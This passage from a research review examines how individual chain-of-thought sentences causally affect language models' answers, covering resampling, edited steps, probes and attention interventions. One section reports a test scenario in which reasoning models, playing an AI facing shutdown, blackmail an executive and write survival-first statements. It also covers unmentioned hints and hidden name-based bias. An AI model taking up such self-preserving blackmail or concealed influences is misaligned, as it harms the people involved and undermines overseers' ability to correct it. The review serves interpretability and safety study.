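### Counting the binary digits of 66666

The main worked example in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits give 20 bits, including any leading zeros. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19.

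The model begins with the obvious approach and arrives at 20. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that end in the right answer falls steadily. Sentence 12 proposes checking the result, possibly by looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 then begins, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666", and proposes converting the number to decimal. At this point the share of right answers rises sharply, and no other sentence in the trace has a higher counterfactual importance. The model calculates

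6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

The number lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), so it has 19 bits. The model identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the arithmetic, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet converted anything.

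Blocking attention revealed links between distant sentences. Blocking sentence 12, which proposes checking the answer of 20, strongly affected the predictions for sentence 43, which reports 19, and for sentence 66, which explains the conflict. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which asks why the answers differ. Bogdan and colleagues call this pattern a tentative circuit. They use "circuit" more loosely than is usual in mechanistic interpretability, since the parts are sentences, the links are changes in prediction, and the operation connecting them is not explained. They also found the links by looking for peaks in a large table of sentence pairs, so the pattern needs testing on other traces.

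The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 on other runs. The run with "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" ended in the right answer. The run with "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110" ended in a wrong answer, although a reader would probably think that sentence the most promising of the five because it shows the leading zero. Single runs prove little, but these two illustrate why a sentence's effect has to be measured rather than judged by how insightful the sentence looks.

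Resampling shows that writing a sentence with roughly the meaning of sentence 13 makes the answer 19 more likely. This is good evidence that the sentence is causally relevant, particularly because the model wrote all the text itself. It does not show how later passes use the sentence. They may follow it as a plan, do the conversion in the text and take the answer from 419,430. Or the sentence may only move the model away from the shortcut of four bits per digit, and the arithmetic may be a post-hoc justification. The jump at sentence 13 would be the same in either case. Changing 419,430 to 600,000 would help to decide between them, because a model that uses the number should then answer 20.

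The measure also averages over the different sentences the model wrote at that point when resampled, so the importance of sentence 13 depends on how often those alternatives led to 19. If most of them had, sentence 13 would have scored close to zero, even though its role in this trace would have been the same.

### When removed content comes back

A model can also repeat an idea after a researcher has removed it, which is a form of overdetermination. If the researcher removes "I should check for leading zeros" from sentence 12 and the model writes it again in sentence 15, the answers will hardly change, and the idea will seem unimportant.

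In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They cut the trace before the sentence, generate a continuation, and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they cut the trace again at that sentence and generate another continuation. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is its resilience. They then define a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

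importance++(S) = D[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Here i is the position of S, and T_j is the sentence at position j of the new continuation. A continuation counts only if no sentence from position i onward resembles S.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario in which a model has an incentive to blackmail someone. The model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model classified the outcomes, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

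Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" appear in some traces and had little measured effect, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, typically disappearing for good after one to four rounds, and their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points. Inserting extra statements about survival also made almost no difference to the rate of blackmail. Plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, had a larger effect. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between the types of sentence, and much of the contrast appeared only after the researchers stopped removed ideas from returning.

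Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements about survival work more as rationalisations than as causes. The evidence supports this for the sentences, but it doesn't rule out a survival motive as a cause. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. Later passes have direct access to all of that, so a concern for survival could shape every plan the model writes, whether or not the text mentions it. Testing the motive would require removing the threat of shutdown from the prompt. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and caution that the model's internal representations may not match its text.

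### Sentences the model would have written itself

Many earlier experiments tested traces by inserting text a researcher had written. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. To make an on-policy edit, which the model plausibly could have written, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those with the desired meaning.

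They compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, proposed a pause or otherwise discouraged the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. Their effects on the final decision clustered near zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

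Another model also classified the text right after the insertion. The table shows how often the reasoning model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but did not change its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
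| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones, but its plan changed nearly as often after off-policy sentences. Most of the difference in final decisions must therefore arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan. In mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The advantage of on-policy edits is well supported for decisions like those in the blackmail scenario, but it does not hold in general.

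On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific. In one trace, the model had just considered whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the on-policy sentence was "However, that's speculative", which dismisses that idea in particular. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could apply to anything. Someone could separate the two explanations by handwriting equally specific sentences. The researchers had an AI agent choose sentences using the model's own probabilities, and these still had less effect than sampled ones. But this doesn't separate the explanations, because a probable sentence can also be vague.

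So when an edited trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have been using the original sentence, or it may have ignored a replacement it didn't write. Artificial text can still have an effect, since the reasoning snippets that Hao and colleagues inserted reliably changed models' outputs. An inserted hint gives the model much more information to act on than a general expression of doubt does.

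### Hints that the trace never mentions

Resampling can also show how an influence that the trace does not mention reaches the answer. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times each way and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

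They then cut each trace after its first sentence, after its second, and so on. They put each partial trace after the same question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. This measures the hint's indirect effect, the part that passes through the words of the trace.

The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted reasoning got longer, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. The model therefore didn't recognise the transplanted reasoning as faulty and start again, even without a hint. Across all the traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint also made it less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, rather than the model simply starting from the answer and inventing support for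 it.

The selection of traces limits this conclusion. Every trace ended in the hinted answer, B, so the share of B answers was bound to be high by the end, and any trace that argues for B would probably push the model towards B. The gradual rise is more informative than the high final share, but a trace could also build the case for B gradually if the model had settled on B from the start. A useful comparison would be with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the share of B answers rose in the same way in those traces, the shape of the curve would not be specific to hints.

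Du and colleagues found a different pattern with a stronger cue when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge moral dilemmas. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue that suggested a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In most of these responses, the answer was practically certain from the start, and no sentence changed its probability much. So although a hint can affect the answer step by step through the trace in one setting, the trace can make little difference in another.

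Macar and colleagues also studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview someone for an IT job. The candidate's name suggested a Black or white man or woman, but the model's traces almost never mentioned race or gender as a reason. The researchers generated 500 traces for each of eight résumés under each name, with one continuation from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to make an interview more likely (a correlation of 0.25). In a regression, which sentences were present accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's race and gender, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% figure comes from correlations among the traces, not from resampling, so it may include sentences that accompany a decision without influencing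 it.

The effects of individual sentences are often hard to guess from their wording. In one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The researchers report that descriptions of the candidate as overqualified were among the strongest arguments against an interview. But in four of the eight résumés, their tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most favoured an interview, by about one point each time. In another résumé, two clusters had nearly identical example sentences about the candidate's listed skills, yet one cluster lowered the chance by 1.9 points and the other raised it by 3.7. Noise could explain some of this, and so could the fact that resampling compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written. "Maybe he's overqualified" may help a candidate if the likely alternative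 was a firm statement that the job is too junior.

### Cheaper ways to estimate importance

Generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences means writing 14,400 partial traces to analyse a single one. Several groups have looked for shortcuts.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method called AttriCoT, which generates no new text. It divides the question, the trace and the answer into units such as sentences. Then it deletes one unit at a time, runs the remaining text through the model once, and records how probable each later unit still is. Finally, it fits a linear equation for each later unit t:

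average log probability of t = constant + sum of the weights of the earlier units that are present

A unit's weight is its estimated influence on t. Computing the weights for every pair of units in a 150-unit text takes only about 150 forward passes.

To test AttriCoT, the researchers deleted the units it ranked as most influential and measured how much the probability of the later unit fell. They compared it with the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* on four models and five datasets, and AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its advantage over the better version of that method ranged from 3% to 19%. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because both the test and AttriCoT delete text and measure log probability. Both methods far outperformed language models that ranked the units by reading them, which is further evidence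 that influence is hard to judge from the text.

AttriCoT keeps all the later text unchanged, so it measures something different from resampling and can't replace it. If the plan to convert 66666 to decimal is deleted, the conversion that follows is still there, and the probability of "19 bits" may hardly change. Under resampling, the conversion would count as an effect of the plan. Wei and colleagues recognise this difference and describe their method as local to a single trace. They also state that it does not address internal mechanisms.

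Another shortcut is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) reports that probes can predict the importance scores that resampling produces, using a tiny fraction of the compute. According to the paper, this suggests that the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artefacts of the measurement. A related proposal, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026), estimates each step's importance from changes in the model's confidence and uses those estimates in training.

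Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment in more detail in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Probes on the activations of five reasoning models separated important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the same traces as text, was right at most 60% of the time. The probes worked before the model had written anything after the step.

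They also deleted as many steps as possible while keeping the answer correct. When Gemini chose the order of deletion, 31% to 43% of the steps remained. Deleting in random order left only 22% to 33%, although this method tried more deletions. Gemini, a capable model, was thus worse than chance at judging from the text which steps could be deleted.

Du and colleagues found that training models to predict consequential steps from the text helped only partly. The trained models reached roughly half of the best score the noisy data allowed on responses with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on responses with right answers. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the wrong answer.

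A successful probe is weaker evidence about the computation than the ICML paper suggests. Activations can contain information that the model never uses, and a probe may detect something that only correlates with importance, such as the start of a new approach. Nikankin and colleagues ran one model's traces through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. The probe predicted which steps mattered to the first model as well as a probe trained on the first model's own activations. This suggests that the probes detect something about the problem and the reasoning so far that any capable model would represent, rather than how one particular model reached its answer. The researchers also used standard interpretability tools to look for what their probes had learned, but found nothing.

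## Editing the steps of a trace, and how the edit can change the mechanism

Resampling can show that a sentence affects the answer, but not whether later steps use the value written in it. The simplest way to test that is to change the value and see whether later values change to match.

Tamera Lanham's group ran an early version of this test in 2023. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the group put a mistake into a trace, let the model continue, and counted how often it still reached its original answer, taking a high count as a sign that the trace was unfaithful. Leo Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, changed randomly chosen numbers in GPT-4's correct solutions to school mathematics problems. According to Kang and colleagues, Gao found overdetermination among the steps and considered whether the edits had side effects. Later experiments confirmed both problems,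 although the first results with edited numbers looked simple.

### Trace tokens as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, propose that a trace token works like a variable in a program, in that it stores a value that later steps read, and overwriting the value changes the result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on two tasks. Without intermediate steps, the model largely failed at the bigger problems in both.

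One task was long multiplication. The training traces gave the digit and carry for each pair of digits, then added up the partial products. The other task was to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The best total for a cell is the number in it plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left:

best(i, j) = max(best(i−1, j), best(i, j−1)) + number(i, j)

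The trace for a grid was simply the list of these totals, row by row.

Zhu and colleagues first removed the words from the multiplication traces, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on these bare results did about as well as models trained on full traces, and sometimes better. Replacing the digits with vectors that encoded the same values barely changed accuracy on multiplication, but lowered it by 9% on four-by-five grids. When a single vector had to cover two neighbouring totals, the model almost always got the larger numbers wrong. They conclude that the form of a stored value matters little, but that a model can do only a limited amount of computation between stored values.

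The researchers then changed one number in a trace that the trained model had written, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so it writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is what long multiplication gives with a carry of 4. Across 9,999 edits to problems with two four-digit numbers, the model produced the result implied by the edit 7,383 times, or 74%.

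In about half of the failures, the model took a shortcut, usually where one factor was 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the right product, apparently by copying 7967 rather than collecting the digits it had just written, which would make those digits a post-hoc justification. Most of the other failures were mistakes in combining or adding the partial results. These don't show that the model ignored the edited number, so the 74% may understate how often it used the number.

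The success rate was higher for grids, but that result is harder to interpret because many edits to a grid should not change the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first row of totals is 15, 20, 79, 141, 163 and the answer is 498. Changing 20 to 25 leaves the answer at 498, because the best path goes down from the first cell and does not use that total. If the score depends only on the final answer, a model that ignored this edit would count as having followed it.

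Both tasks also made the model likely to follow its trace. The model could not solve the larger problems without a trace, and its training examples all used a single procedure and contained no mistakes to correct. A reasoning model, by contrast, has often learned to go back and fix errors, and it may be able to solve an easy problem without its trace.

### Scoring every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, extended number editing to ordinary mathematical traces. They call their measure the True-Thinking Score. For a step s with earlier steps C, it is

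TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the answer the model gives after its full trace. P is the probability of y when the model has to answer immediately after s. The versions marked ′ have small random changes to their numbers, while the question stays the same.

Replacing s with s′ while the earlier steps are intact shows whether the answer needs s, and doing so while they are damaged shows whether a correct s can lead the model to y with little other support. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of y from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are damaged. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. A step that checks a correct calculation might have a very small first difference and a large second one, because the check matters only if the calculation is wrong.

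Most steps score very low. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average step score on AIME competition problems was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". A later revision of their paper covers models from 2026. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace.

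The score evidently tracks something useful, because deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened traces. They report a 66% reduction in length on MATH, but in their table the average fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

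However, a low score does not show that a step did nothing. The score relies on forced answers, which tend to miss the effect of plans. Because the question is always left intact, a model that can answer an easy problem directly will also give y in all four conditions, even if it used the step when it wrote the trace. "Decorative" is therefore too strong a word for a step the model could have managed without.

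A high score can be misleading as well. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) examined tests that corrupt steps in traces ending with a statement of the answer. When Garcia removed only that statement and kept all the reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B became about 19 times less sensitive to corruption near the end of the trace. Such tests had largely measured where the answer appeared in the trace. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, possibly in part because they are more likely to contain the answer. Garcia recommends checking what the model answers from the question alone, noting where the answer appears in the trace, and corrupting every position in turn.

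Zhao and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the activations that controls whether a model uses a step. At a given layer, they averaged the activations at the end of high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones to get a vector, the "TrueThinking direction". They then tested it on steps with altered numbers. If the model still answered correctly after an altered step, it seemed to be ignoring that step, so they added the vector to the step's activations. The answer should become wrong if the vector makes the model use the step. They also subtracted the vector from the activations of altered steps that had misled the model, to see whether the right answer returned.

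On AMC competition problems, adding the vector turned 55.0% of the distilled Qwen model's right answers into wrong ones at the most effective layer, compared with 4.0% for a random vector. Subtracting it corrected 55.7% of wrong answers, compared with 26.9% for a random vector. Adding the vector increased attention to the step by 193% on average. The effects were weaker in a Llama model, where adding the vector changed only 17.6% of answers on AMC, and subtracting it on MATH corrected 54.2% of answers, compared with 47.9% for a random vector.

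The Qwen results are good evidence that a direction in the activations affects how much a model relies on a step. But the test counted any wrong answer as a success, not just the one that follows from the altered number. So some of the changed answers may come from a general disturbance that a random vector of the same size doesn't cause.

### Changing one number in an addition

Kang and colleagues studied a much simpler task in far more detail. Their manuscript, a master's project at Brown University, is marked as submitted to the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). They told GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with open weights, to add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. They then put its traces into a standard format, which gave them 256 traces that were identical except for the numbers, like the trace for 111 + 435 used earlier to illustrate causal abstraction. The model can do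 this task without writing any steps, so it was uncertain whether the steps would matter.

The first experiment changed one number and recorded only the next number the model wrote. The replacement came from a problem in which the second number had a different hundreds digit, such as 111 + 535. In the step the researchers call Summation 2, the trace then reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", and a model that relies on the 611 should write 641. The model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time on average over five such steps, and 21.1% of the time for Summation 2.

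One of the five steps only required the model to copy a total. After the total in "541 + 5 = 546" was changed to 646, the model completed "So the sum is" with the edited total about half the time and the original total the rest of the time. It could have produced the original total by adding 541 and 5, which were still in the edited trace. The result therefore doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. In an appendix, they report that this step seems to depend on several sources of the original answer.

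The most informative results are in another appendix, which compares changing the first copy of 511, the second copy, or both:

| Text before the model writes the next number | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| 111 + 400 = **611**, 511 + 30 = | 9.4% |
| 111 + 400 = 511, **611** + 30 = | 21.1% |
| 111 + 400 = **611**, **611** + 30 = | 100.0% |

When both copies were edited to 611, the model wrote 641 every time, even though 111 + 400 is not 611 and the correct numbers were still in the question. Depending on whether they edited one copy or both, a researcher would have concluded that the model mostly ignores this number or that it relies on it completely.

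The final answer followed the same pattern. The total appears twice in the trace's closing sentences. Editing only the second occurrence never changed the answer given to the user, but editing both changed it 99.2% of the time.

Kang and colleagues suggest that when the two copies of 511 disagree, the model usually goes back to the original question, works out what the intermediate sum must be for the final total to be right, and so justifies an answer it already has. As part of their argument, they add the separate rates for edits to the various parts of the trace and find that these edits account for only 40.6% of cases. But these rates can't be added, because editing each copy of 511 alone gives 9.4% and 21.1%, a total of 30.5%, while editing both gives 100%. The model could also get 541 from the question by adding 111 and 430, without knowing the final total.

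The other edits suggest that the rate depends on which numbers agree. When the researchers put 611 in front of "+ 30" and also changed the earlier "111 + 400" to match it, the rate rose from 21.1% to 52.7%, although the other copy was still 511. The changed sum adds up to 611, so the remaining 511 looks like the mistake.

### What the model does if it can keep writing

In their second experiment, Kang and colleagues made the same kind of edit but let the model finish the trace. They edited each of the 256 traces at 12 positions, giving 3,072 continuations. Two people classified 60 of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all of them.

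| What happened after the edit | People (60) | Claude (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: the error carried through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: an extra step led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: the steps led to a wrong total, but the model stated the right one | 13.3% | 6.0% |

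A typical correction is "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". The model can write that question mark when it is free to continue right after the wrong sum. In the 100% result, where the model did not correct 111 + 400 = 611, the researchers had also supplied the comma and the second 611, so it could not write a question mark after the first.

These results show why the early measure of faithfulness was poor. Lanham's group counted how often the model reached its original answer despite an error. Correcting the error to reach the right answer and following it to a wrong one both suggest that the model is using its written steps, but the early measure would count most corrections as evidence that the trace was unfaithful.

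Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs of justification. Override is the clearer sign. In one example, the steps for 148 + 753 lead to 601, but the model then writes "So the sum is 901?" The 901 must have come from somewhere other than those steps. Their example of recovery is less convincing. After an edit to the breakdown of 175, the model continued "252 + 500 - 325". Since 500 − 325 is 175, the model may only have repaired the breakdown, which doesn't require knowing the total of 427. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that even corrections are ambiguous, because a model that had already computed the right total could use it to detect the error.

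### Editing later layers and freezing attention

The remaining two experiments examined why the model usually wrote 541 after a single copy was edited to 611. Kang and colleagues suspected that the network detects the conflict between the copies and then takes less information from the edited one. If so, the edit would change the mechanism it was supposed to measure.

In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues left the text alone and replaced the activations at the position of 511 with those from the matching position in the other problem, one layer at a time. Replacements in roughly layers 5 to 19 mostly led to 641, while earlier and later ones mostly left 541 in place. Late replacements probably fail because information about the number has already moved to other positions. Kang and colleagues think early ones fail because the first few layers check the number against the rest of the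 trace, whereas a replacement made after those layers is not checked.

Another possible explanation is that the middle-layer activations from the other run already contain the next number, 641, as well as 611. The source problems differed only in the hundreds digit, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. A source such as 111 + 527, which contains 611 but continues with 631, could have distinguished between them.

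The fourth experiment tested the role of attention directly. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information each position takes from every earlier one. The network normally computes these weights for each text, so an edit can change them. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other addition problems with undisturbed traces. They ran the 256 edited traces while forcing the network to use the recorded patterns. Because all the traces had the same format, each position had the same role in every problem.

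| Attention while the model processed the edited trace | Followed the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from undisturbed traces | 73.3% |
| Frozen to patterns from edited traces | 14.7% |

The last row is the control. If freezing attention were enough to make the model use the edited number, freezing it to patterns from edited traces should also have raised the rate, but this lowered it slightly. The difference between 73.3% and 14.7% therefore depends on which patterns the network used. This supports the idea that the network takes the value from the 511 in front of "+ 30" in an undisturbed run and draws on other sources after an edit.

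Kang and colleagues also looked for what causes attention to shift. Earlier research had found a vector that makes models more likely to backtrack, and they took it to represent something like doubt. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model followed the edited number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between the activations of edited and unedited traces was small and barely resembled this vector. Subtracting "doubt" might make the model more likely to accept any number, whether or not the edit had raised doubt. Kang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

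In the addition experiments, "detecting" an edit need only mean that two numbers disagree and that attention changes as a result. The model need not represent that a researcher tampered with the text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open models that someone might have altered their traces, and asked whether this had happened. The models did only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so, even when half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. These edits were insertions, deletions, paraphrases and replacements rather than wrong numbers, so the results don't conflict with those of the addition experiments.

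### Backup routes and dormant routes

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is weak evidence that the model didn't use the original step. After the edit, the model may have read the value from another copy, gone back to the question, or corrected the error in later text. In each case, it could still have used the original step the way the trace suggests when nothing was edited.

Researchers had already found something similar inside single forward passes. As Kang and colleagues recount, Thomas McGrath's group reported in 2023 that when they disabled one part of a language model, other parts often compensated and preserved the model's output, which the group called the hydra effect. Other researchers had found backup attention heads, which take over a task when the heads that usually perform it stop working.

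Kang and colleagues argue that their finding goes further. The earlier backups did the same job as the parts they replaced, so the model's behaviour stayed the same. In the addition task, the switch changes whether the trace correctly describes how the model got the next number. One wrong digit is also enough to cause the switch, without removing a whole component.

The switch is partial. The model often gave both the original number and the edited one a reasonably high probability in the same run. This suggests that several routes are active at once and that an edit changes their relative weight. A trace could then describe an unedited run mostly correctly but the same run poorly after an edit.

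A longer trace gives a model many more steps from which to recover what an edit removes. Nikankin and colleagues edited individual steps in four ways: deleting the step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with an average from ten other traces. The outcomes were highly correlated across all four, even though paraphrasing, unlike deletion, keeps the step's meaning. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the model could usually recover the answer from other steps.

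Interventions can also cause the opposite error, making an unused part of the network look important. According to Kang and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov's group showed in 2024 that changing a representation that normally has no effect can activate a dormant pathway and alter the output. A researcher would then conclude that the representation has a role it doesn't have in ordinary use. This is more likely when researchers add vectors, replace activations or freeze attention, because these changes can put the network into states that no text would produce. Editing the text carries less risk, since the network processes the new token as it would any other.

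### Whether freezing attention is a fair test

The frozen-attention experiment is of the kind more likely to change the mechanism, because it combines the attention weights of a consistent trace with the contents of an inconsistent one, a state that doesn't arise naturally. It also prevents attention from shifting to other tokens, so the design itself causes some increase in reliance on the edited number. The experiment shows that ordinary attention can carry the edited token's value to the next sum. It doesn't prove that this was the only route in the undisturbed run, or even the main one in every run.

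Freezing can badly disrupt other steps. In the first summation, frozen patterns from edited traces made the model write random numbers close to the correct or the predicted one. In the step that copies the total, both kinds of frozen pattern made the model follow the edit less often. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing generally harms the network, and that the original answer tends to survive because more routes lead to it. They may be right, but then the explanation for Summation 2 doesn't fully apply to the other steps. The effect of edits also varied with the setting. With other instructions, and in a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the model followed the edited number either almost always or almost never at most steps.

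Another study found the opposite relation between text edits and changes to activations. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models a list of facts about invented names, such as "The r of X is Y", and questions that required chaining two to six facts. The models wrote down the name they reached at each step. For every step, the researchers chose a different name that would lead to a known alternative answer. Changing the name in the text led Qwen3-4B to that answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the activations at the name's position in layer 8 did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% at random positions.

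Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps. But replacing activations leaves the original name visible in the text, and the layers below the replacement have already processed it. The lower rate for activation replacement may reflect this incomplete intervention. Even replacing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Text edits probably worked better here than in the addition task because the model could easily add 111 and 430 from the question, but had to follow the chain of facts again to replace a missing name.

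The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Replacing activations led to the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases for questions with two facts, but only 29.7% for questions with six. So models don't always rely more on their steps as problems get longer.

### What a less disturbing test would need

A fairer edit would leave the trace consistent. The experiment that changed both copies of 511 comes close, needs no changes to activations, and resembles a natural mistake. When the model only had to copy an intermediate sum, such as 511, to the start of the next addition, it copied the edited number 100% of the time. So if it wrote 611 by mistake, it would almost certainly write 611 again at the start of the next sum. The model would almost never write a trace in which 511 turns into 611 between two sums, so an edit that produces one is off-policy in the sense that Macar and colleagues use.

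A researcher could also measure how much an edit disturbs the network. If attention after the edit stays within the range seen in ordinary runs, the edit is more likely to have left the mechanism unchanged. When several copies or routes could supply the answer, the researcher should change them both separately and together, because either result alone can mislead.

The least artificial mistakes to test are those a model makes without any intervention. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used such mistakes in an experiment with two versions of a model, saved at different stages of training. Both versions wrote traces for 100 addition problems. The earlier version got 10 wrong, although both versions answered those 10 correctly when given no trace. When given the earlier version's 10 faulty traces, the later version repeated the wrong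 answer seven times and gave the right one three times.

Nobody had altered these traces, so the result is good evidence that a naturally written trace can lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise get the right one. But the traces included their wrong final answers, and Garcia's results suggest that the model may have copied the answer without using the steps before it. Cutting each trace just after the original mistake and letting the model continue would show whether the mistake also carries through the calculation.

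## Whether a written step matches the computation that wrote it

Editing a number in a trace tests how the model uses a step, but not how it produced that step. Suppose a trace gives the cosine of a large number as 0.8 and then multiplies 0.8 by 5. If changing 0.8 to 0.6 turns the product from 4 into 3, the later steps use the number as the trace describes. But the model may have calculated the cosine, guessed it, or worked back to 0.8 from a user's claim that the product is 4. Researchers have to examine the activations in the forward pass that produced "0.8" to distinguish these cases.

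### How to build an attribution graph

The most detailed tool for this is the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to produce a particular token and how those features influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build one.

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so neurons make poor units of explanation. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. It has far more units than the original, but only about a hundred are active at each token. These units are the features. Each one reads the activations at its own layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones:

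a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

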